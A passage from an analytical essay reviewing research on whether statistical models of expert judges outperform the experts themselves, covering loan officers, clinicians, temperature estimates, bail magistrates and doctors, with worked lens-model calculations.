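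Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, tested the theory on production planning at an electronics firm. The managers had limited information about future sales when they drew up their initial plans, and a rule based on their average past behaviour did considerably better than those plans. They later revised the plans with reliable information about the sales of particular items, and these decisions were clearly better than the rule's.

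This comparison is useful because the information changed while the firm and the kind of decision stayed the same. When the managers had little information, their departures from their usual practice were mostly noise. Once they had good or bad news about a specific product, they were responding to it, and a rule that averaged over their past behaviour could not make the same adjustment. Hammond's clinicians improved for a similar reason when they could read the Rorschach transcripts as well as the scores. Before replacing a manager with a rule, a firm can often find out which of these situations it is in by asking what information the manager uses that the rule does not.

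Bowman also assumed that a manager's average behaviour is sound. Remus tested this with students in an introductory business course, who ran simulated companies for eight rounds of a competitive game. He fitted linear rules to their decisions on price, marketing and production volume, which predicted the decisions well. The lower-ranked teams were more erratic than the higher-ranked ones, as Bowman's theory implies, but they were also more biased, which the theory does not imply. *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, a later journal article on the same game, also reports that both erratic and biased decisions varied with a team's rank.

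Applying a weak team's policy consistently would therefore have corrected only some of its errors. Remus also found that bias fell as the students learned during the game, so a rule fitted to the early rounds would have kept making mistakes that the team was about to stop making. Bowman had experienced managers in mind, and their average decisions may well be better than those of beginners. Still, the game's results show the need to check whether decisions are sound on average.

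### Monthly temperatures in 24 cities

Hardy and colleagues ran an experiment with far more judges than any earlier one and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each of the 1,440 participants estimated the average high temperature in every month of the year for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. To help with their estimates, some participants, chosen at random, picked a large American city before each set and saw a curve of its monthly temperatures.

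The participants' estimates were off by an average of 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit without assistance and 12.7 degrees with it. Replacing their estimates with a model's predictions reduced the error by 0.75 degrees for the unassisted group and 0.63 degrees for the assisted group, about 5% in each case. The gain was largest for the Southern Hemisphere cities and smaller for the foreign cities in the Northern Hemisphere. The American cities showed no clear gain.

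These models served a different purpose from Goldberg's. Hardy and colleagues fitted a separate smooth curve to each participant's 12 estimates for each city, making 4,320 curves with month as the only cue. The curves don't capture how a participant judges latitude or distance from the sea, and they can't produce estimates for a new city. They can only correct one month's estimate using the same person's estimates for that city in the other months.

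A much cruder method did about as well. It replaced each estimate with the average of the estimates for the month before and the month after. If someone enters 60 degrees for March, 75 for April and 64 for May, April becomes 62. The experiment is therefore good evidence that smoothing a person's related estimates makes those estimates more accurate, but only indirect evidence that a model of how someone weighs cues will beat that person on new cases.

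Smoothing could also have reduced the error by flattening the seasons, which has nothing to do with removing lapses. For a regular yearly cycle, replacing each month with the average of the two months on either side shrinks the difference between summer and winter by about 13%, and the fitted curves, which had a penalty on large coefficients, would tend to shrink it too. If a participant forgets that the seasons are reversed and gives Sydney a hot July and a cold January, flattening that curve brings it closer to the truth, even if the participant made no random errors. For an American city whose seasons the participant knows, the same flattening adds error, which could cancel the benefit of removing lapses.

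That would produce the pattern Hardy and colleagues found, with the most benefit in the south and no clear benefit at home. It would also mean that some of the gain came from reducing a systematic mistake. The two explanations predict different results for participants who put Sydney's summer in the right months. If smoothing mainly removes lapses, it should help them too, but if it mainly reduces the error from reversed seasons, it should help them little or even make their estimates worse.

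## Disputed replications and the average size of the gain

The clinicians at Goldberg's site E beat their models on one group of patients. In 1976 Libby reported the same result for a whole study, in a paper subtitled *Some Conflicting Evidence*. He gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 large industrial corporations and asked them to predict bankruptcy. According to Armstrong, a linear model of an officer was more accurate than the officer only 23% of the time, or in about 10 of the 43 pairs.

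Goldberg replied in the same journal volume, under the subtitle *Just How Conflicting Is That Evidence?* The ratios were severely skewed, with similar values for most firms and extreme values for a few. He transformed them to reduce the skew, leaving the officers' predictions and the firms' outcomes unchanged, and repeated the analysis. The models now predicted better than the officers in 72% of the pairs, or about 31 of 43.

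### Why skewed ratios hurt a linear model

An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm's current ratio is its short-term assets divided by its short-term debts. Suppose a loan officer's safety rating rises one point each time this ratio doubles, and an analyst fits a straight line to the officer's ratings of five firms.

| Current ratio | Officer's rating | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
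| 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 6 | 6.3 |

The last firm's ratio is so far from the others that the line has to pass close to that firm, which makes the line too flat for the rest. The officer rates a firm with a ratio of 2 as two points safer than a firm with a ratio of 0.5, but the model's predictions for them differ by only 0.4. If bankruptcies happen mostly at the low end, the model has lost the officer's most useful distinction. Its predictions still correlate .91 with the ratings, so a high $R_s$ doesn't rule out this problem. The line would fit perfectly if the cue were the logarithm of the ratio.

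Transforming the ratios can move the officer's skill from $C$ into the first term of the lens model equation, just as adding the product of two MMPI scores would for a clinician who reads them in combination. So the two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a model of a loan officer. A weighted sum of transformed ratios is not a linear function of the ratios the officers saw, so Libby's result still stands for the linear model that uses the untransformed ratios.

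Goldberg's version matters more to a bank deciding whether to use such a model, because the bank can transform the ratios without outcome data. An analyst can see the skew in the ratios and check which version predicts the officers' judgments better. But several transformations are possible, neither square roots nor logarithms suit every ratio, and Goldberg chose his knowing that the raw ratios had favoured the officers. He also tested the models on the same 60 firms he used to fit them.

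Later research suggests that the curves are real. Taoushianis, a finance researcher at the University of Southampton, found that simple transformations of financial ratios substantially improved bankruptcy predictions for new cases. Those models predicted outcomes rather than loan officers' judgments, so they don't show whether loan officers know about the curves. *Expert, linear models, and nonlinear models of expert decision making* (Kim and McLeod, 1999) compared two linear and two nonlinear models of experts predicting bankruptcy. The nonlinear models captured more of what was valid in the experts' nonlinear strategies. Even so, both nonlinear models and one of the linear ones only equalled the experts' average accuracy, and the most accurate expert beat all four.

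The loan officers also had little to gain from a model. When Libby showed them ten of the firms twice, they gave the same answer 89% of the time, though some saw the repeats in a single sitting and may have remembered them. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average improvement in Goldberg's version at only .03. Armstrong classes the same result as a large gain because he looked at how often the models did better, and a model can do better in most comparisons by a very small margin.

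### What the reviews found

In the earliest review, from 1981, Camerer concluded that models nearly always improve slightly on the experts they imitate. He based this on the mathematical condition for a model to outperform its expert, combined with results from many studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann object that Camerer included laboratory tasks, which may not resemble professional work.

Armstrong's 2001 review covered every published comparison he could find, and he sent his coding of each paper to its researchers for checking. The models were more accurate in eight of the eleven studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Armstrong counted Goldberg's version of the loan officer study among the eight. If he had used Libby's version, the models would have been more accurate in seven studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

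Four of the eight wins, including that one, come from studies that tested the models on the same cases used to fit them. The other four come from Goldberg's clinicians, Dawes's very small admissions sample, five securities analysts and three job interviewers. The models of the job interviewers clearly beat two of the interviewers and tied with the third, but the individual predictions correlated only about .06 with later job performance.

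The models did worse than the judges in only one of the eleven studies, which was by far the largest. In that study, published in 2000, 116 interviewers for the Israeli military predicted how well 26,197 conscripts would do. Measured against disciplinary offences over three years, the interviewers' validity was .230 and their models' was .216. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave conscripts credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with good discipline, and that the models applied this mistake consistently. That could explain why both validities were low, but not why the models' was lower. A badly chosen weight lowers $G$ for both judge and model, and as long as $G$ is positive, the judge can be more accurate than the model only if $C$ is positive.

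Karelaia and Hogarth's study was much larger. Their 2007 working paper, which preceded the 2008 journal version, covers 78 papers and 259 task environments, with almost 320,000 judgments. The average judge's validity was .55 and the average model's was .64. But most of these environments were laboratory tasks and most of the judges were novices. The models' average gain was .10 in the laboratory and .06 in field studies.

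Kaufmann and Wittmann included only tasks that resembled real decisions, which left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The average gain was .07. They say that the model won in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results contains 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. The median on the list is .04. Of Goldberg's seven sites, the list appears to include only B, where the models won narrowly, and E, where they lost.

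The two recent reviews also use different sources for the disputed loan officer result. Kaufmann and Wittmann credit their figure of .03 to Goldberg and do not cite Libby, while Karelaia and Hogarth list Libby's paper as a source but not Goldberg's reply. The choice hardly affects either average because each review covers so many other tasks.

### Testing the averages

Both reviews calculate the gain as $G\,R_e - r_a$, usually with indices from the same cases used to fit the regressions. Karelaia and Hogarth say that a real test of a judge model requires new cases. Reusing the same cases can inflate the gain, especially when there are many cues and few cases, because an overfitted model reproduces some of the judge's correct hunches about those particular people, even hunches based on something outside the cues. That accuracy doesn't carry over to new people. When Goldberg tested his clinicians'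 models on new patients, he found a drop of .01, which would remove about a ninth of a gain of .09 but a third of a gain of .03.

Karelaia and Hogarth's figures have a further bias towards the model. Many experiments did not report $C$, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. They also calculated some of the other missing indices from the lens model equation. Zero is a reasonable guess for artificial tasks, where the experimenter often generates the right answers from a weighted sum plus chance. But when $C$ is zero, the equation gives a gain of $G\,R_e(1-R_s)$. So wherever they calculated the judge's or the model's validity on this assumption, the model could do worse than the judge only if $G$ was negative.

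One small study has a surprisingly large effect on Kaufmann and Wittmann's results. Eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale and a psychology examination, some from interviews and some from written profiles. The listed gains for the four tasks are .73, .67, .01 and .29. Without this study, the overall gain falls from .07 to .06 and the gain for novices from .12 to .10.

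The two largest figures are probably mistakes. If $C$ is near zero, a gain of .73 requires an $R_s$ below .27. But the students judged 50 interviews using 12 cues, and a regression with that many cues and cases would give an $R_s$ of about .5 even if they had written down random numbers. Kaufmann and Wittmann's own table also lists a gain of .08 for this study, taken from Camerer's review.

Kaufmann and Wittmann checked for publication bias with a method called trim-and-fill. If researchers leave unwelcome results unpublished, the published results will be lopsided around their average, and the method adds imaginary results until they are symmetrical. Here it added 12 tasks and raised the gain from .07 to .10. The lopsidedness more likely comes from mixing very different tasks than from unpublished studies in which models did especially well, since trim-and-fill assumes that all the results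 scatter evenly around one average. Researchers also seem unlikely to have hidden such studies in a field that found them exciting. I would not treat .10 as a better estimate, and the method can't rule out ordinary publication bias.

Their largest estimate comes from correcting for measurement error, which raises the gain from .07 to .23 on the 44 tasks with enough information. Such corrections are sound in principle. If a hospital records its diagnoses carelessly, both the clinician and the model will look less accurate than they are, and the difference between them will look smaller. But a noisy criterion lowers both validities in the same proportion, so by itself it could shrink a true gain of .23 to .07 only if two measurements of the criterion correlated at about .09. Criteria such as bankruptcies, temperatures and IQ scores are far more reliable than that.

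Most of the increase must therefore come from corrections to other parts of the equation, such as those for errors in the cues or in the judgments. Those corrections estimate how well a model would do with error-free information, which nobody has. A hospital that replaces a clinician with a model will still have to use imperfect test scores, so the uncorrected figure is closer to what it can expect.

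### Tasks that the judges won

Three of the eleven losses in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list are only .01. The others are larger:

| Task | Judges | Cases | Cues | Model's validity minus judge's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ from Rorschach scores | 5 students | 30 | 10 | −.19 |
| IQ from Rorschach scores | 10 clinicians of varying experience | 30 | 10 | −.17 and −.14 |
| Success of life-insurance agents | 16 managers | 160 | 5 | −.08 |
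| Sales forecasts | 24 psychology students | 40 | not known | −.07 |
| Truthfulness from polygraph records | 6 interpreters | 30 | 3–4 | −.06 |
| Psychosis at Goldberg's site E | 29 clinicians | 181 | 11 | −.05 |
| Prescribing an antidepressant | 40 general practitioners | 20 | 8 | −.05 |

The Rorschach losses are the most striking, because fitting 10 cues to only 30 patients gave the models an advantage. But they don't show that clinicians generally beat their models at this task. Kaufmann and Wittmann also list the ten clinicians whose Rorschach judgments Hammond analysed, and the models of those clinicians have a gain of .05. The regression for those clinicians used 19 cues for 78 patients, so the small gain may not hold for new patients.

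The managers in the life-insurance study had 64 pieces of information about each agent, which the researchers reduced to five for the models. The polygraph interpreters worked from the records of each examination, while their models had three or four measurements. In both studies the judges probably used information that the models lacked. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages are consistent with this: the models' average gain was .10 when the experimenter gave judges the cue values, but .05 when judges had to work out the values themselves.

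Reviewers disagree about the life-insurance result. Armstrong reports that the models improved slightly on the individual managers and counts the study as a tie, whereas Kaufmann and Wittmann list a clear loss for the models. Both reviews give the same number of managers and cases, so the discrepancy probably comes from a misreading or from the use of different comparisons within the study. It would be unwise to rely on either figure.

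In the study of general practitioners, the criterion was the opinion of an expert on prescribing guidelines, so the doctors' advantage means only that they agreed with that expert more closely than their models did.

### Experts and novices

Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate an average gain of .03 for models of experts, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .10, and .12 for models of novices, with an interval from .03 to .20. They conclude that there is no clear evidence that expertise matters. The intervals overlap, but they are poor measures of the uncertainty because their widths match the formula for a single correlation measured on as many people as there were judges (532 experts or 578 novices). A gain is the difference between two correlations from the same cases, and its uncertainty depends on how much it varies between judges and tasks.

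We can get a rough alternative from their list of results. In the 28 tasks where all the judges were experts, the models did better than the judges in 19, worse in 8 and equally well in one. The average gain, with each task counting equally, is .02, and the variation between tasks suggests a true average between about −.01 and .04. For novices, leaving out the study with the implausible figures, the same calculation gives .08, with a range of about .02 to .14. These ranges are only approximate because several tasks come from the same study, but they suggest that the gain is smaller for experts than for novices and may be close to zero.

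Weighting the expert tasks by their number of judges also gives an average gain of about .02, not the published .03. Nearly a quarter of that weight comes from one study, in which 123 hospital doctors estimated the state of intensive-care patients' circulation. The models of these doctors had a gain of .05. All 123 were counted as experts, but 105 were house staff, who are mostly doctors still in training. Without that study, the average gain for experts is about .01.

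Karelaia and Hogarth's figures show the same gradient. The average gain was .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts. Putting their average indices into the lens model equation shows roughly where the difference comes from:

| | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ | Lost through inconsistency | Gained by departing from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .14 | .01 |
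| Experts | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .09 | .06 |

The experts lost less through inconsistency, partly because they were slightly more consistent and partly because their weighted-sum rules were less accurate. They recovered most of that loss by departing from the rules in ways that matched the outcome, while the novices recovered almost none of theirs. Because the table uses averages, it reproduces the published gains closely but not exactly.

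Experts and novices mostly did different tasks, so the comparison does not prove that becoming an expert makes a person harder to improve on. The experts often diagnosed illness or predicted violence. Among the novices, the largest believable gains, from .16 to .24, come from students who estimated marathon times from descriptions of the runners. Many of the laboratory tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth's data also left little room for $C$ to differ from zero, whoever the judge was.

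A fair test would give both groups the same cases. Two studies in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list did this, and neither found much difference between the groups. In one, two experienced weather forecasters and two students predicted temperature and rainfall, and the average gain was .00 on all four tasks. In the other, clinicians and students estimated IQ from the same Rorschach scores, and both groups beat their models by similar amounts. The studies had only four and fifteen judges, respectively, which is too few to settle the question.

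The expert and novice column headings for Kaufmann and Wittmann's corrected figures have probably been swapped. As printed, the corrected gain is .22 for experts and .17 for novices, which reverses the gradient. The uncorrected gains printed beside these are .13 for experts and .02 for novices, but in their main overall figures novices have the larger uncorrected gain. With the headings exchanged, the corrected gain is larger for novices too.

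An organisation that employs experienced professionals should therefore expect a linear model to be about as accurate as they are, not noticeably better. Such a model can still be worth using because it saves time. Armstrong describes a hospital where 12 physicians each spent about eight minutes on each of 200 internship applicants' files and then met for two full days, which took about 64 physician-days in total. He estimates that with a judge model, a clerk could have entered the data in less than a day.

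## Whether the part the model leaves out is noise or knowledge

A judge model leaves out everything in the judgments that it cannot predict. This was a loss for the experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, because their departures from their own rules made up for most of the accuracy they lost through inconsistency.

Part of what the model discards is occasion noise, which is never worth keeping. The rest is stable, meaning that the judge would depart from her rule in the same way if she saw the case again. Such departures can come from information that the analyst left out of the model, or from combining cues in some way other than adding them up. Either can make a judge more accurate or less. Take a loan officer whose judge model is a weighted sum of a few recorded facts about each firm:

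| What she responds to | A habit that makes her more accurate | A habit that makes her less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Something outside the cues | She marks a firm down after hearing that its biggest customer is about to close | She marks a firm down because its director reminds her of a borrower who cheated her |
| A combination of cues | She treats heavy debt as dangerous mainly when the firm is also short of cash | She ignores heavy debt if the firm is over fifty years old, though old firms fail just as easily |

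The model drops all four habits, apart from whatever trace of them a weighted sum can imitate.

### Asking the same question twice

A low $R_s$ does not prove that a judge is unreliable. To measure reliability, the analyst has to show the judge some of the same files again, after enough time for her to forget her answers, and correlate the two sets of judgments. If her lapses on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, this correlation, $r_{tt}$, is the share of the variance in her judgments that is stable. The variance then splits into three parts:

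$$1 = \underbrace{R_s^2}_{\text{weighted-sum rule}} + \underbrace{(r_{tt}-R_s^2)}_{\text{stable departures}} + \underbrace{(1-r_{tt})}_{\text{occasion noise}}$$

Here are two invented judges who both have an $R_s$ of .70:

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second judgments | .90 | .55 |
| Weighted-sum rule | 49% | 49% |
| Stable departures | 41% | 6% |
| Occasion noise | 10% | 45% |

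An analyst who had only one set of judgments from each person could not tell P and Q apart. Replacing Q with a linear model would remove almost nothing but noise, while replacing P with one would discard much of what she does consistently, possibly for good reasons.

Some studies did include repeats. In one that Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 faculty members at Bowling Green State University assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues, and the researchers repeated 25 of the 175 profiles to measure reliability. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study of nine nuclear medicine physicians that included 60 repeated cases among 280. These are too few repeats to estimate any one person's reliability precisely. A correlation of .80 from 25 repeats is compatible with a true value from about .59 to .91, and with 60 repeats the range is still about .69 to .88.

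When a judge sees a case a second time, the file also has to contain everything she had the first time. If a clinician interviews a patient and later sees only the test scores, anything she learned from the interview will look like noise. But a judge who remembers her first answer will seem more reliable than she is.

Once we know the judge's reliability, we can compare the judge model with another remedy, averaging many independent judgments she makes of the same case. This removes her lapses but keeps her stable departures from the model, and its validity would be $r_a/\sqrt{r_{tt}}$. With Karelaia and Hogarth's averages of .55 for the judge and .64 for her model, the two remedies would be equally good at a reliability of .74. If her reliability were lower, her long-run average would beat her model, which would mean that her stable departures were making her more accurate on balance. If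 it were higher, they would be making her less accurate.

Repeats alone can't reveal whether a particular habit is right. The loan officer will dislike the director on both occasions.

### The professor with the broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book did more than any other to promote formulas, also gave the standard example of when to ignore one. If a formula gives a .90 probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

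The formula leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one. A judge model has the same problem. If a decisive fact appears in one file in 500, the analyst may have only one example of it or none, which isn't enough to estimate a weight. People don't need examples to account for a broken leg, because they already know how it affects someone's plans for the evening.

A probability of .90 that the professor will go out means odds of nine to one, so new information should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. "He looked tired at lunch" almost certainly doesn't, though it may feel like the same kind of evidence to the person who noticed it.

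A correct override of this kind barely affects validity, because it changes one case in several hundred. So the averages in the last section can't show whether an expert should overrule a formula when she learns something rare and decisive. They are more relevant to an expert who overrules it in a third of her cases, since facts that rare can't justify so many overrides.

### Pathologists who saw more than they could add up

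In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients. They rated nine features of each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. As Dawes recounts, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. But a regression on the pathologists' own ratings of the nine features did predict survival. The pathologists had identified useful information in the slides but lost its predictive value when they combined it into a single rating.

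Copying the pathologists' overall judgments would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a change in validity of −.01 for their judge models, as the lens model equation leads us to expect when a judge's rule has almost no validity. The improvement required records of survival. It also required the pathologists, since a formula that uses nine ratings of a slide needs somebody to make those ratings for every new patient. (The comparison is a little hard on them, because they were rating severity and not predicting months of survival.)

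The average $C$ in Karelaia and Hogarth's data also suggests that experts know more than the analysts record. It was .03 when the experimenter gave judges the cue values, but .13 when judges had to work out those values themselves and often had to decide what to look at. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that these judges relied on information missing from the models. Some of the gap may arise because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zeros where $C$ was missing, since experimenters usually supply the cues.

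### Half model, half manager

If an expert's departures from the model contain some knowledge, an organisation can keep part of them by combining the expert's forecasts with the model's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either the manager or the model alone. On cross-validated data, it explained an average of .09, or 16%, more of the variance than the better of the two. Those figures imply a rise in variance explained from about .56 to .65, and in validity from about .75 to .81.

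People often cite this paper for its subtitle, *50% Model + 50% Manager*. Blattberg and Hoch assess the equal mix as a rule of thumb, and the .09 is their figure for combining the two sources. Their models were database models, which learn from past results, not models of the managers. The study is therefore good evidence that managers knew things the company's data did not contain, but it does not test judgmental bootstrapping.

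We can work out from the lens model what would happen if an analyst averaged a judge with her own judge model. Her judgment is the model's prediction plus a residual, $\hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$, so the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{Y}_s + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s) = \hat{Y}_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_s$$

Averaging the expert's judgments with her model's predictions keeps her rule in full and halves every departure from it. With the average indices for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the judge's validity is .48, the model's is .50 and the mixture's is .51. Whenever $G$ and $C$ are both positive, keeping some fraction of each departure is more accurate than discarding the departures completely. For these experts, the best fraction is about a third. But an extra .01 hardly justifies having the expert judge every new case, and combining her judgments with an outcome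 model, when one exists, should help more because it doesn't share her mistaken weights.

Siemsen, who studies forecasting at the University of Wisconsin, suggests dividing the information as well as the work. He advises music and entertainment companies to give people the contextual data and statistical models the historical data, then reconcile the two forecasts, most simply by averaging them. People then work with the data likely to reveal broken-leg cases, and they don't have to do the adding up that Einhorn's pathologists did badly.

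### Bail judges in New York

Judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial see things that no court database holds, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If judges use these observations well, they should do better than a model that lacks them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested this on more than half a million cases from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

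Their main model was an outcome model, trained on records of who failed to appear. In their simulations, jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk could either reduce failures to appear (which the paper calls crime for short) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. This extends Meehl's result to modern machine learning, but it leaves open whether the judges' departures from their own habits were noise or knowledge.

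Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model on the judges' decisions. They used it to rank defendants by how likely judges were to release someone with the same recorded facts, then simulated releasing people in that order. The simulated decisions were better than the judges' actual ones. They concluded that whatever made judges depart from the model's predictions, perhaps a passing mood or a defendant's striking appearance, was a source of error and not of useful private information.

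The result is strong evidence that the judges' departures from the model did more harm than good, but it doesn't show that they were only noise. By Goldberg's condition, a model of a judge's decisions can outperform her even when her departures from it contain some knowledge. The model also learned from many judges at once, so it averaged out their individual peculiarities as well as their lapses. In Goldberg's study of clinicians, pooling produced the largest improvement.

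Whether a defendant is recorded as released also depends on more than the judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge sets bail and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. Two defendants with identical records and identical bail can end up one at home and one in jail because only one has a cousin with savings. If a model treats release as the judge's decision, this difference will look like inconsistency by the judge.

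### Outcomes that nobody observed

All these comparisons face the *selective labels* problem. Analysts can observe whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a man whom the judge jailed. An analyst might fill in his missing outcome from released defendants with similar records. But if the judge jailed him because he announced that he was leaving the country, he was a much worse risk than they were, and the analyst will count the algorithm's mistake as a good recommendation.

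*Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, criticises a 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia for filling in outcomes this way, because the method ignores anything the judges knew that was not in the records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five ways of handling missing outcomes and found that the choice of method changed both the bail models' predictions and how the models used the facts of a case.

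Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the differences between lenient and strict judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 and 15 miss court. The analyst has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. All 90 were actually released, so the analyst knows which of them missed court. If six of the ten did, the remaining 80 include only 12 who did, and the algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with three fewer people missing court.

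Matching the release rate matters because a judge who jails more people will nearly always have fewer failures, whatever her skill. But the method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes and check how the results changed when they assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than released ones with similar records. Their claims about whom else to jail are therefore better supported than their claims about whom to release.

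### When the model can learn the exceptions

Much of this argument depends on the model being simple. A flexible model, such as a neural network, can learn that heavy debt matters mainly when cash is short. It then captures a part of the judge's skill that a simple model would leave in the remainder.

A judge's reliability, $r_{tt}$, limits how well any model of the file can predict her single judgments of new cases, because the correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_{tt}}$. Suppose her reliability is .81, which makes the limit .90. A weighted sum correlates .70 with her judgments, and a neural network correlates .85. Stable variance makes up 81% of the total variance in her judgments. The weighted sum explains 49% of the total and the network explains 72%, so the network has recovered 23 of the 32 percentage points of stable variance that the weighted sum missed. If a model reached .90, everything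 it left out would be occasion noise, at least if the judge had only the same file to work from.

The network learns mistaken exceptions in the same way. The loan officer's leniency towards old firms is as regular as her sound treatment of debt and cash, and nothing in her ratings distinguishes the two. If her bad exceptions outweigh her good ones, the network will predict her ratings better than the weighted sum does but predict bankruptcies worse, so a closer fit to the judge is not evidence of better judgments.

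*The Judge Variable* (2025) illustrates this with six asylum judges, three who grant asylum unusually often and three who rarely or never do. Predictions became more accurate when the data contained only these six, because removing the moderate judges left patterns that were easy to learn. Their predictability is no reason to think they were right more often, since regular habits can be mistaken. Ashesh Rambachan estimates, in a paper covered by Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct given defendants' characteristics.

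### Looking inside the unpredictable decisions

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the decisions that flexible models got wrong. They studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decided in 22,361 cases whether to release someone on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front. For each magistrate, they generated all the small decision trees that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. They called a decision unexplainable if every one of these trees predicted it wrongly. The share of unexplainable decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

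They then read the hearing records and arrest documents for a sample of these cases. Every case involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or some detail of the case that the magistrate mentioned. The charges from outside the county are clearly valid information that the cues didn't include. Where the database was wrong about a defendant, the mistake may have been the model's rather than the magistrate's.

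The details mentioned at the hearings are harder to interpret. Someone who already knows that a decision was surprising can usually find something in the hearing that explains it, so we would need to know how often similar details come up in cases that the trees predicted correctly. The study also did not examine what defendants did afterwards, so we can't tell whether magistrates were right to be swayed.

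The magistrates' other decisions also follow formulas less closely than the headline figures suggest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree reproduced at least 85% of decisions, but only after Manchanda and colleagues set aside the unexplainable cases. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would have been nearly as accurate overall. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. The 76% figure is the closest substitute in court records for having a magistrate judge the same case twice, but it understates reliability if the matched cases differed in ways that mattered.

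*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) uses agreement between judges to assess how much relevant information is missing from United States immigration court records. If asylum judges respond in the same way to facts missing from the records, two of them should agree on a case more often than the recorded facts imply. The study calculates how much more often for judges in New York City and West Los Angeles, under several assumptions about how strongly the missing facts influence them. Even with a strong influence, agreement rose by at most about 9%, and only for a few judges. The study infers that the missing facts hold little further relevant information. However, agreement in these courts was already high and had little room to rise, which weakens that inference. Differences between cases and judges mattered more in courts with intermediate grant rates, such as Baltimore's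 30.8%.

Doctors' disagreements give a better reason to hesitate before calling unexplained variation noise. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses disagreements among physicians assessing AI systems' answers to health questions. None of the recorded features explained more than about 3% of the variation. But the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Physicians may have been filling the gaps with different assumptions. An analyst who attributed all the unexplained variation to carelessness would miss the simple remedy of finding out the missing facts.

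### Testing doctors' choices against outcomes

To tell whether the part the model leaves out is noise or knowledge, we need to know whether people do better when experts depart from the rule. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) shows how to approach this by combining a randomised trial of a treatment with records of ordinary care for the same kind of patient. Suppose that 70% of patients in the trial recover with the treatment and 60% recover without it, and that doctors in ordinary practice treat half their patients. If the doctors' choices were unrelated to who benefits, 65% of their patients would recover, halfway between the two trial results. If 68% actually recover, the doctors' choices must reflect useful information about individual patients.

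And yet treating everyone would be better still, at 70%. The doctors know something, but on average they don't know enough to justify departing from the simple rule. Individual doctors may still beat it. On the assumption that no doctor does worse than treating nobody, Shahn and Stensrud derive an upper limit on the share of patient visits that are with doctors who do at least as well as treating everyone:

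$$\frac{\text{ordinary care} - \text{treating nobody}}{\text{treating everyone} - \text{treating nobody}} = \frac{68-60}{70-60} = 80\%$$

This is only an upper bound, and the true share could be much lower. The bound also holds only if doctors who treat more readily don't see systematically different patients, but they might if patients likely to benefit go to hospitals where doctors treat more readily.

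The rule in this test is a treatment policy from a trial, not a copy of the doctor, but a hospital could test a judge model in a similar way. When a doctor's decision differs from the model's prediction, the hospital could choose between the two at random, provided both were medically acceptable. Comparing the two groups' recoveries would directly measure how much the doctors' departures from the model help or harm patients, without the need to estimate missing outcomes.

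## Whether the gain comes from the expert or from the formula

When a model of an expert's judgments is more accurate than the expert, the usual explanation is that her rule is sound and the model applies it more consistently than she does. Bowman, Goldberg and Dawes all took this view, in which the model improves on her by distilling her expertise.

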